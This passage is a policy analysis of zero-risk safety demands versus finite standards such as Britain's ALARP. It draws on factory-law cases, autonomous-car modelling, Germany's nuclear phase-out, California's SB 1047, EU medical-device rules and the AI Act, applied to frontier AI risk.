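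The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its earlier policy had said it would not train or deploy more capable models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish regular reports on risk.

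Anthropic argues mainly from marginal risk, saying that a pause by one company does little good if its competitors release similar models a few months later. This may be true, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. Every other leading developer can also use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause, however high the total risk becomes.

None of these revisions appears to have responded to a demand for zero risk. Anthropic dropped a finite commitment, and the main reason it gave was competition, so a company can abandon a finite limit under commercial pressure even when nobody has demanded zero risk. The nearest thing to such a demand was Anthropic's own practice of applying stricter safeguards when it could not clearly rule out a dangerous ability. Ruling out dangerous abilities became harder as models improved, and Anthropic's complaint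 about inconclusive tests partly reflects that.

Anthropic could withdraw its commitment without permission from a court or legislature because it had written the commitment itself. The FDA and the EPA could not do the same with the Delaney clause. They argued in court for a floor below which a risk would not count, and lost. The EPA then had to wait for Congress to change the law.

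## How unmeetable duties stop work or shift risk elsewhere

An official who must enforce a zero-risk requirement, and has no power to redefine it, has a duty that nobody can meet. For example, the official may keep a wet staircase closed, but the people who used it still have to get upstairs by some other route, which has risks of its own.

Suppose 190 of the 200 people a day now take the lift, and the other ten, too impatient to wait, climb a metal ladder at the back of the building. If one climb in 20,000 ends in a fall, someone will fall about every five and a half years. That is about five times as often as on the repaired stairs, which would have caused about one fall in 27 years. The officer's file on the staircase lists no falls, because nobody asked the officer to count falls from ladders.

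Let *r* be the risk of each trip by the stairs, *s* the risk of each trip by the ladder, and *f* the share of people who switch to the ladder. If the lift is harmless, closing the stairs prevents injuries only if

*f* × *s* < *r*

Here *r* is about one in two million, *s* is one in 20,000 and *f* is 5%. The closure does harm because *f* × *s* is one in 400,000, which is greater than *r*. If the ladder had a locked gate, the closure would have done some good. The officer can't tell whether a closure will help or harm without finding out *f* and *s*, and someone responsible only for eliminating risk on the stairs has little reason to find out.

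### A grinding wheel that nobody could lawfully use

In 1951 a steelworks fitter named Frost was grinding a piece of metal when it jerked forward and trapped his thumb against the wheel. The Factories Act 1937 required employers to keep "every dangerous part of any machinery" securely fenced. This wheel had a hood above and a rest below, with six or seven inches exposed between them for the work. According to the Court of Appeal's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1954), the trial judge thought that was secure enough. He said the company could have covered the wheel completely, "but then it would be no use as a machine".

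Frost won his appeal by two judges to one. Lord Justice Somervell, who dissented, thought that Parliament "cannot have intended to prohibit the use of rotating grindstones". But an earlier decision, which bound the court, had accepted that the fencing duty could make a machine unusable. The company appealed to the House of Lords. The headnote of *John Summers & Sons Ld. v Frost* (1955) lists "Compliance with Act rendering machine unusable" among the issues, and the judges did not accept it as a defence. They treated the duty as absolute and, as LawTeacher's *John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* notes, did not hold Frost partly to blame.

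British factories evidently kept grinding metal by hand after the ruling, although taken literally it should have stopped them. Sixteen years later, Oldridge (1971), in *know the law*, a column for people who ran lorry fleets, remarked that even the smallest repair workshop probably had a grinder. Employers seem to have accepted that they would pay if somebody got hurt, much as the Post Office had to pay for the broken bicycle brake. That arrangement compensates injured workers, but if everyone who owns a grinder is breaking the rule, a careful employer can't use it to tell how much precaution is enough.

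Judges had meanwhile been narrowing the same duty. In 1946 the House of Lords rejected a claim by a woman whose saw had thrown a splinter into her eye, because a fence was there "to keep the worker out". In 1962 a lathe worker lost because his tool, not his hand, had touched the revolving jaws. In a 1963 debate recorded in Hansard, Lord Denning, a senior judge, called the law "illogical, inconsistent and absurd". One of his examples was an abrasive wheel apt to burst at 4,000 revolutions a minute. Under the recent rulings, the Act did not require a fence against the fragments. An employer therefore had to protect workers' thumbs so thoroughly that the wheel was useless, but was liable for injuries from a bursting wheel only if the worker could prove negligence.

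Lord Reid, who had sat in some of these cases, blamed the judges' narrowing of the duty on additions to the 1937 Act that had probably misled the court, so the duty's strictness may not have been the reason. He and Denning also disagreed about the remedy. Denning considered the absolute duty one of the best laws of the century and wanted Parliament to restore it. Reid replied that the Act existed mainly to prevent accidents, and that paying damages afterwards was "only a second best". He wanted detailed regulations that would tell employers and inspectors which machines needed a fence.

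The law on grinding wheels eventually came close to what Reid had asked for. From April 1971, as Oldridge explained, the Abrasive Wheels Regulations required a guard on every moving wheel unless the work made one impracticable, and the guard could leave exposed the part of the wheel in use. Employers had to set the work rest as close to the wheel as practicable, a duty directly relevant to accidents like Frost's. The guards also had to contain the pieces of a broken wheel, so far as was reasonably practicable. Oldridge knew of a young man who had tested a repaired grinder without its guard. The stone disintegrated, a piece entered his skull, and he never worked again. The new duty was less strict as written than the old one, but employers could comply with it, and it covered that accident.

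### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

Nobody had to give up grinding, so the case does not show what is lost when work stops. One well-known attempt to estimate such a loss concerns self-driving cars, which many people say they would use only if the cars were much safer than human drivers.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in the US in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They are 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of all miles by 2060. In the other scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then trust them more, and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40. In the model, the early cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070 and the late ones save 580,000, so waiting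 leads to about 520,000 more deaths.

Mediocre cars themselves save hardly any of those lives. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that are 10% safer cover 5% of all miles, they prevent about 185 deaths a year. If cars that are 90% safer cover 80% of the miles, they prevent more than 26,000 a year. Most of the difference between the scenarios arises decades later, because the country that started in 2020 has far more good cars on the road in, say, 2050.

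The result depends on assuming that the strict rule delays sales by 20 years and that cars improve mainly by driving among the public. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect with test fleets and simulators by 2025, the same rule would cause a small fraction of 520,000 deaths. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and RAND reports that early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them. This is reassuring about the choice of numbers, but less so about the model's structure, which all 500 scenarios share. RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and states that neither he nor those companies influenced the work.

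Events have since diverged from both scenarios. No company was selling a driverless car to the public in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, instead built up a taxi service a few cities at a time. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers reported in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* that the company's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by that January, with about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable roads. If that is right, the cars were close to RAND's "nearly perfect" ten years before the early scenario has them reach it, and Waymo got them there without millions of private owners to learn from.

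These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, and they are based on few serious crashes. They also provide little evidence about deaths. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, so by the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars were less deadly than average. That makes a strict entry rule even harder to apply. Kalra herself pointed out that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

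A demand for zero risk didn't cause the delay so far. The 2017 federal guidelines were voluntary, and the engineering turned out to be hard. Even the strict rule in the model allows a car that causes a tenth of the usual deaths. A zero-risk rule would keep the cars off the road permanently, so none of the 1.1 million lives would be saved. The 520,000 figure is a forecast of what a severe rule might do, and no country has tried one.

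The totals also leave out a reason for some caution. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a modest delay would, and concluded that the right standard probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, partly because officials said the company had not been open about what happened, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. Waymo kept its permits, so the state was punishing one operator rather than demanding zero risk from all of them.

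### Coal in place of nuclear power

Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government shut down almost half of the country's nuclear capacity, and it soon decided to close the rest by 2022. Researchers could then look for the effects of this withdrawal in power station records.

In a doctoral thesis, *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, Jarvis (2020) estimated the effects of the closures up to 2019, in joint work with the economists Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data from German power stations to predict each station's output from demand, weather, fuel prices and other factors. They ran the model once with the closures and once as if the reactors had kept going. With the closures, nuclear output was 56 terawatt-hours a year lower, a drop of about 40%. Fossil-fuel stations produced about 32 terawatt-hours more,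 over half of it from hard coal, and Germany imported more electricity.

Burning coal releases fine particles and gases that shorten people's lives. Jarvis multiplied each station's extra emissions by published estimates of the harm they do and arrived at about 700 additional deaths a year. A separate method, based on readings from air-quality monitors near the power stations, gave about 370. The often-quoted figure of 1,100 deaths comes from an earlier version of the work. It also appears in the thesis's conclusion, but the thesis's own tables don't support it. After adding higher operating costs and subtracting the benefits of less nuclear risk and waste, Jarvis put the net cost at about €3 billion a year. The journal version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion.

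These results come from comparing what happened with a hypothetical Germany that kept its reactors open. The thesis had to assume how much of the country's new wind and solar power was built because of the closures. The main estimate puts this at 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2020. If the figure was 60, the extra pollution almost disappears by the end of the period, but the cost of subsidies offsets the savings. The estimate excludes deaths abroad from generating the electricity Germany imported. It also excludes climate damage, because the European Union caps emissions from power stations, so a rise in Germany should force a fall elsewhere.

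The benefit of avoiding a nuclear accident is the least certain number, and a defender of the phase-out would naturally dispute it. Jarvis valued the avoided accidents and waste at €3 per megawatt-hour, or about €0.2 billion a year, and found that even ten times that benefit would usually not cover the cost of the phase-out. A cruder calculation gives a similar answer. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large radioactive releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the eight reactors that Germany closed in 2011 would have had one such accident about every 900 years. Jarvis cites estimates of $330 billion to $750 billion for the cost of Fukushima. Spread over 900 years, the higher estimate comes to about $0.8 billion a year. A German accident would have to cost three or four times the higher estimate for the closures to pay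 for themselves, which is conceivable near a large city but a lot to assume.

It is harder to say whether a demand for zero risk caused the closures. In June 2011 Angela Merkel, then chancellor, told parliament that people could accept the residual risk of nuclear power only if they were convinced that, as far as anyone could judge, an accident would not happen. After Fukushima she was no longer convinced. Her condition comes very close to a demand for zero risk. But Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, traces the opposition to a popular movement of the 1970s that helped to found the Green party, and many of its members objected to nuclear waste as much as to accidents. An earlier government had legislated for a gradual phase-out in 2002, and Merkel's government had postponed it only months before Fukushima. The 2011 closures would have caused fewer deaths than Jarvis estimates if measured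 against the 2002 timetable, because several of the reactors would have shut within a few years anyway.

The choice of coal was also a separate decision, since Germany could have closed its dirtiest coal stations first and its reactors later. Yet in a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people who remember Chernobyl can easily picture a nuclear accident, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from lung disease to a particular power station.

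### SB 1047 and the guarantee it did not require

Because a demand for zero risk can stop useful work, opponents of a rule can attack it by claiming that it makes such a demand, even when it doesn't. This happened in California in 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to reduce the risk of catastrophes from the most powerful AI models.

The March version of the bill centred on a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer would have to show that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. A capability was hazardous if it made certain harms significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The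 developer had to allow for changes outside experts might later make to the model, and to certify its determination under penalty of perjury before training began.

Someone who read no further than "exclude the possibility" could fairly have called the requirement unmeetable for the strongest models. "Reasonably" softens the phrase, but the wording still implies zero risk. Tests that fail to find a capability can't rule it out, let alone rule out what a skilled outsider might add.

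However, a developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model. Developers had to meet the strict-sounding test only if they wanted to skip the safeguards. The others had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and test the model after training. Some risk was allowed, and they had to stop only if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that someone could use the model to cause one of the listed harms. The Judiciary Committee also describes a provision for honest mistakes, under which a developer that reported a wrong determination in time and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements would count as having complied.

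Later drafts of California's AI safety bill instead asked developers for "reasonable assurance" of safety. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) collects opponents' claims about the bill. Opponents said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which a group of researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI scientist at Stanford, objected that programmers would have to "predict every possible use of their model". Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

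Brookings agrees with the Caltech researchers about guarantees but argues that they were wrong about the bill. When they published their letter, the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so a developer who made an honest mistake would not have committed it. The bill also applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train or over $10 million to adapt, which excluded almost every start-up.

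Some of the opposition was better founded. An early requirement that developers be able to shut down their models seemed to rule out publishing a model for anyone to download, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. A June amendment narrowed the requirement, but Brookings concedes that its wording remained ambiguous until August. Other critics thought the state should regulate how people use AI, not its development, a view that doesn't depend on believing that anyone has demanded a guarantee.

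In August the legislature changed the standard again. It required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks and removed the penalty of perjury. It also allowed the attorney general to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, a change Anthropic had asked for. Brookings thinks the talk of guarantees probably helped to remove "reasonable assurance", and that the new wording likely meant less rigour but more legal certainty, because courts have interpreted reasonable care for hundreds of years. It adds that existing law already expected reasonable care from AI developers, so the bill by then mostly spelled out a duty they already had.

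Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm. He did not accuse the bill of demanding certainty, so the veto is poor evidence that the charge of absolutism defeated it. The amendments are better evidence that the charge weakened the bill. Wiener's drafters had made the charge easier for opponents to bring by starting with the phrase "exclude the possibility", and a disclaimer added later was never repeated as widely as the word "guarantee".

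### Pauses in frontier AI

Y Combinator and the bill's other opponents predicted paralysis, but so far nobody seems to have observed it among the leading AI developers. No law has required these developers to show zero risk. When a company's own policy threatened to delay its work, as Anthropic's commitment to pause did, the company rewrote the policy. The bills now before Congress could demand more of developers, though they don't require zero risk either.

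A developer could also choose to pause even if nobody demanded zero risk. Such a pause would differ from the closed staircase if the company planned work to do during it and set an end date. A promise to wait until the filters against misuse are good enough would be vaguer, because the company can't tell when to stop waiting unless it decides how many dangerous requests the filters may miss. Without that limit, its staff could keep arguing for one more improvement indefinitely. Commercial pressure would probably end the wait, but then competition would have determined how much misuse the company accepted.

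A pause by one company might also do little to reduce the risk, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its commitment. In the staircase example, the pausing company's competitors correspond to the ladder, and *f* is the share of customers who would switch to them.

People who want to prohibit superintelligence, such as the researchers at MIRI, would not call stopping a distortion. If no developer can meet the standard and everyone stops, they have got what they asked for. An owner who wants safer stairs can complain about an officer who can never approve them, but a neighbour who thinks the building should have no upper floor has no reason to. Supporters of a ban still have to answer whether it would shift the risk elsewhere, as with the ladder. If one country bans the work and its researchers move to another with weaker rules, *f* is large and the ban may do more harm than good. That gives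 campaigners a strong reason to want an international ban with inspectors, and gives their opponents a strong reason to ask how anyone would enforce it.

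## As low as reasonably practicable, and the disputes about it

A finite safety standard needs a rule for when people can stop adding precautions. In Britain, the usual rule is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", with its test of gross disproportion. Under that test, the owner of the wet staircase would probably have to fit a second handrail but could refuse to install an escalator.

### The colliery case behind the rule

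The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner named Edwards, who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to keep the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

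The Coal Board objected to the cost of shoring up every road in its mines, but it lost the case. Some roads were secure and showed no sign of failing, so the cost of shoring up all of them was irrelevant. Timber already supported half of the section that collapsed, and supporting the rest would have cost little compared with the danger to life.

The judges held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. HSE tells its staff that this differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, and must justify any refusal. In HSE's example, £1 million is obviously too much to spend to spare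 five employees bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how large a disproportion counts as "gross", and HSE has only rules of thumb. It told the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that companies should spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect workers. For members of the public, the multiple was two if the risk was low and ten if it was high.

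Most decisions are made without a cost-benefit calculation. Inspectors compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice, such as an official code or an industry standard, and a company that wants to do something else must show that its alternative protects people at least as well. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for a decision, or as a justification for doing less than good practice requires.

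### Three bands, and a limit above them all

ALARP applies within a wider framework that HSE first published in 1988. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's principles, and HSE says that it still relies on them. The framework sorts risks into three bands, with these guideline figures from HSE's 2001 account:

| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the operator must do |
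| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP, and keep reviewing it |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

HSE's upper limit on risk applies however large the benefits, with narrow exceptions such as firefighters who take extreme risks for a short time to save lives. HSE bases the limit on the principle that everybody has an unconditional right to some protection, and lets costs count only below it. A pure cost-benefit rule would let a factory expose one worker to almost any danger if its products helped enough other people.

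In practice the limits seldom determine what a firm must do. In 1999–2000 about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, and about one worker in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related industries. A building firm whose workers faced a risk just under the limit of 1 in 1,000 would be about 20 times as dangerous as its industry's average, and inspectors would almost certainly find something reasonably practicable for it to do. Treating the limit as the standard is therefore a mistake. Safety consultants, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, have complained about misuse of such figures.

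HSE has another limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of chemical and oil installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the risk there, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable.

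### A worked example

Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would kill ten workers. Its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, and a new safety system would cut that to 1 in 100,000 for the plant's remaining 25 years. The number of deaths the system can expect to prevent is

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 10 × 25 = 0.0225

British officials put a money value on preventing a death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, and £2 million is a convenient round figure for today. At that value the system is worth £45,000. If the operator has to spend up to ten times the benefit, the limit is £450,000, so it must install the system if it costs £300,000 but not £1 million.

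The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| What changes | Ceiling | System costing £300,000 | System costing £1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | £450,000 | Must install | May refuse |
| Multiple of 3 instead of 10 | £135,000 | May refuse | May refuse |
| Accident three times as likely, before and after | £1.35 million | Must install | Must install |
| Accident a third as likely, before and after | £150,000 | May refuse | May refuse |
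| Plant closes in 5 years | £90,000 | May refuse | May refuse |
| Accident kills 100 people | £4.5 million | Must install | Must install |

This sensitivity matters because nobody knows the chance of a rare accident precisely. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's advice held by a pipeline operators' association, warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. An operator that hasn't already used cautious figures therefore can't rule out a measure on cost unless it costs at least three times the ceiling. A £1 million system costs only 2.2 times the ceiling of £450,000, so an inspector could ask the operator to justify its estimates. Discounting makes less difference. At the 1.5% a year that HSE recommends for safety benefits, the £45,000 benefit shrinks to about £37,000, and the operator must still install the £300,000 system.

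Now suppose the ten people are the plant's neighbours, and the accident's yearly chance is 1 in 5,000 before the system and 1 in 100,000 after it. The ceiling rises to £950,000, so on cost alone the operator could still refuse the £1 million system. But each neighbour faces a yearly risk of death of 1 in 5,000, twice the limit for the public. However useful the plant is, the operator must install the system, get below the limit another way or stop operating.

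The sums can look very small. The draft checklist considers an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Eliminating that risk for 25 years is worth £8,200 at 2003 values, and the company might have to spend about ten times that, or £82,000. The figure is low because the plant has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of such an explosion in those 25 years. A country with 4,000 such plants should expect one explosion, on average, over the same period.

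### Why the European Commission objected

In 2007 the European Commission lost a case against Britain that was largely about who is responsible for an accident after a company has lawfully refused a precaution. Suppose the operator refuses the £1 million system and ten workers die. In a British criminal court, it could defend itself by proving that the system's cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. According to *The Oracle has spoken* (Stewart, 2007), a commentary for Scottish lawyers, the Commission would have excused only accidents caused by outside events unconnected with the working conditions the employer controlled.

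That position is more coherent than a demand for zero risk, but the Commission had to show that it was already European law. Britain replied that the directive did not make employers liable without fault, and the European Court of Justice agreed. Stewart explains that the judges read the directive as requiring employers to take particular preventive measures, not to guarantee a result. In a passage reproduced by Global Health Rights, a database of court rulings, the judges also complained that the Commission had not explained what the employer's duty involved apart from liability after an accident.

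Stewart found it odd that the Commission had brought this case. The British provision it challenged creates only criminal liability, and the defence of reasonable practicability rarely succeeds there. He thought the ruling left open how judges should read the same phrase in more specific safety regulations. Ireland had meanwhile kept the phrase but redefined it to fit the directive's narrow exceptions, apparently to the Commission's satisfaction.

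In HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), Bill Callaghan, chair of the commission that oversaw HSE, welcomed the ruling and said that Britain had the best occupational safety record in Europe. If he was right, a country can have few workplace deaths under a qualified duty. The qualification may not be the reason, since countries also differ in how many miners and fishermen they employ.

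### Medical devices and "as far as possible"

The Commission had more success with medical devices. European law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The usual guide was ISO 14971, an international standard that treated the phrase much like ALARP and let manufacturers consider cost. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that the Commission objected in 2010. The standard's 2012 European edition then told manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible, "without there being room for economic considerations".

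Read literally, that rule sets no limit on what a manufacturer must do. The maker of a heart monitor can always add another alarm, a spare battery or a further year of trials. The organisations that certify devices reported that it was now unclear how far a manufacturer had to go before selling a product. At least one adviser told companies that wanted to consider the economics of risk to do so in a separate document. Manufacturers still had budgets, and the rule gave them a reason to keep cost out of the file that an assessor would read, though this advice doesn't show how many did so.

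In practice, assessors came to accept "state of the art" precautions as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think the term meant something close to current good practice in the industry. If they are right, the absolute rule came to require roughly what British inspectors use as their starting point, but with less open reasoning about cost.

A 2017 regulation softened the phrase, so manufacturers must now reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, a surgical tool that cuts with an electric current would burn fewer patients at lower power. But if it no longer cut properly, patients would be worse off overall, so the manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power. The definition doesn't mention cost. Guidance on ISO 14971 allows manufacturers to consider cost when a precaution would make a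 device too expensive to be available, but not as an excuse for unnecessary risk.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

When the European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, it copied the phrase "as far as possible" from the EU's medical device rules but left out the definition that softened it there. Article 9 of the draft would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through design, and to judge any remaining risk "acceptable". High-risk systems included those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a public service.

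The Council, which represents national governments, amended the article to cover only risks that developers could reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information. The European Parliament replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible" and wanted developers to weigh precautions against a system's benefits.

The final text of 2024 combines the two. Developers must reduce risks as far as technically feasible, but the article covers only risks they can reasonably reduce, and it calls for an appropriate balance in choosing measures. The residual risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable" (quoted in Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

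"Technically feasible" is hardly less strict than "possible" if a court reads it alone. A company that screens job applications could feasibly pay three people to recheck every rejection. The references to reasonableness and balance suggest that it doesn't have to, but the article doesn't specify how far costs must exceed benefits before the company can refuse. ALARP at least establishes whether costs or benefits should prevail when the two are close.

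Fraser and Bello y Villarino had recommended ALARP as a compromise while the three bodies were still negotiating. They argue that it openly favours safety, that risk managers already understand it, and that a multiple which rises with the danger suits AI, where some harms are unlikely but very severe. They also thought "as far as possible" would leave the real decision to technical standards bodies and the existing practice of large companies. In early 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. If leading companies define the state of the art, one that accepts more risk for commercial reasons can lower the legal standard for everyone.

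They concede that strict wording has some value as a signal that regulators won't tolerate recklessness, and that companies will use any flexibility to save money. As a remedy, they propose that regulators write detailed guidance and that the people affected have a say in what counts as acceptable.

As adopted, the Act was to apply Article 9 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. European law is furthest from absolute wording for the most capable general-purpose models, where the possible harm is greatest. Article 9 doesn't govern these models as such. Instead, the Act provides for codes of practice whose risk measures, as Koessler and colleagues point out, must be proportionate to the severity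 and probability of the risks.

### The company does the sums

An obvious objection to ALARP is that the company that would pay for a precaution also calculates whether it is worth the money. In its advice, HSE expects companies to be tempted to skew the calculation. Under the draft checklist in UKOPA's files, an operator can't base its estimate on the price of a luxury version of a safety measure when a plain one would do. An oil company that shuts a platform for safety work can't count the oil left in the ground as lost, because it can sell the oil later. HSE also ignores whether a company can afford a precaution, so a struggling firm owes its workers the same protection as a rich one.

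These checks work only if the inspector reads and understands the analysis. The adviser who signed off the Nimrod safety case had not read it. The problem is worse in AI, because the developer has the model, most of the test results and many of the people who understand them. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. A regulator could reduce the developer's advantage by giving outside experts enough access to redo the analysis.

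By design, the checklist counts safety benefits to the whole community but only the operator's own costs. A railway deciding on a safety measure need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. HSE regards that as a question for government. ALARP therefore doesn't stop a company from shifting risk elsewhere, as closing the staircase shifted it to the ladder. An AI developer following these rules couldn't refuse a precaution on the grounds that delay would deprive patients of a cure, but it also wouldn't have to consider whether its customers would switch to a less careful competitor.

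A manager can use the same calculation to justify removing a safeguard. Suppose the chemical plant already has the safety system, which costs £40,000 a year to run. It prevents 0.0009 deaths a year, a benefit valued at £1,800, or £18,000 after multiplying by ten. By that reasoning, the manager may switch it off. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE document on major hazards, says the law prevents HSE from accepting a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. But HSE lets a company drop precautions that it adopted voluntarily and that go beyond good practice. It also accepts weaker controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought.

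Good practice is therefore the minimum, but AI doesn't yet have a firmly established set of good practices. Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most advanced AI, and say that emerging practices often conflict with established risk management. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, an inspector would have had no recognised code to judge the change against.

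### A price on a life

Many people dislike ALARP because it puts a price on lives. HSE replies that this price measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. The £1 million isn't a valuation of any particular person or the compensation a court would award.

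Decisions about safety systems imply a price for preventing a death, even when the operator refuses to name one. An operator that installs the £300,000 system pays about £13 million for each expected death prevented, and one that rejects the £1 million system declines to pay £44 million. *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, written for British officials, recommends using evidence-based values more widely to make decisions more consistent. According to the guidance, this should increase spending on safety in some areas and reduce it in others.

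The figure is open to dispute. Thomas (2019), an engineer who helped to develop a rival method based on gains in life expectancy, says the official way of valuing a prevented death "has now lost credibility". But in the worked example, doubling the figure to £4 million raises the ceiling to £900,000 without changing either decision, whereas tripling the chance of the accident reverses one of them.

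Officials don't always follow the cost-benefit calculation either. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though few people had died on such trips. The public wanted strict control of companies that take children into danger, and HSE treats such concerns as a legitimate reason to impose stricter controls than the calculation supports.

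### Sums without probabilities

The most serious objection is that a new technology has no accident record to estimate probabilities from. British inspectors have dealt with milder versions of this problem. In 1993 HSE studied a street fair in Pinner, on the edge of London, where about 50,000 people crowd into narrow streets among modern fairground rides. It ranked the dangers on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" without calculating probabilities. The organisers rearranged the fair, and crowd safety had improved significantly by the following year.

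For less familiar hazards, HSE builds scenarios of how the harm could happen and makes its most pessimistic assumptions where it knows least. If scientists only suspect that a chemical causes cancer, for example, HSE may assume that it does and impose very strict controls. It also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

This works well when people understand the hazard, such as how a crowd gets crushed or roughly what a carcinogen does. For loss of control over a highly capable AI, honest estimates could differ by a factor of 1,000, which would put the ceiling in the worked example anywhere from £450,000 to £450 million. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk so unreliable that, for now, they should inform decisions but not determine them.

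ALARP can still be useful without reliable numbers, because some precautions are plainly worth the money and effort. A developer doesn't need a probability to know it should keep a record of what its agents do, or test a model before giving it access to a payment system. But without a probability, nobody can determine whether the remaining risk is below the upper limit. If it isn't, the developer has to stop even after taking every reasonable precaution.

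### When everyone is exposed

HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, because members of the public have the risk imposed on them by others. Most people exposed to advanced AI are in the same position, and many of them will never use it. But even the stricter limit is far too loose for a risk that everyone shares. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be just within the tolerable band, and the chance of extinction within a century would be about 1%.

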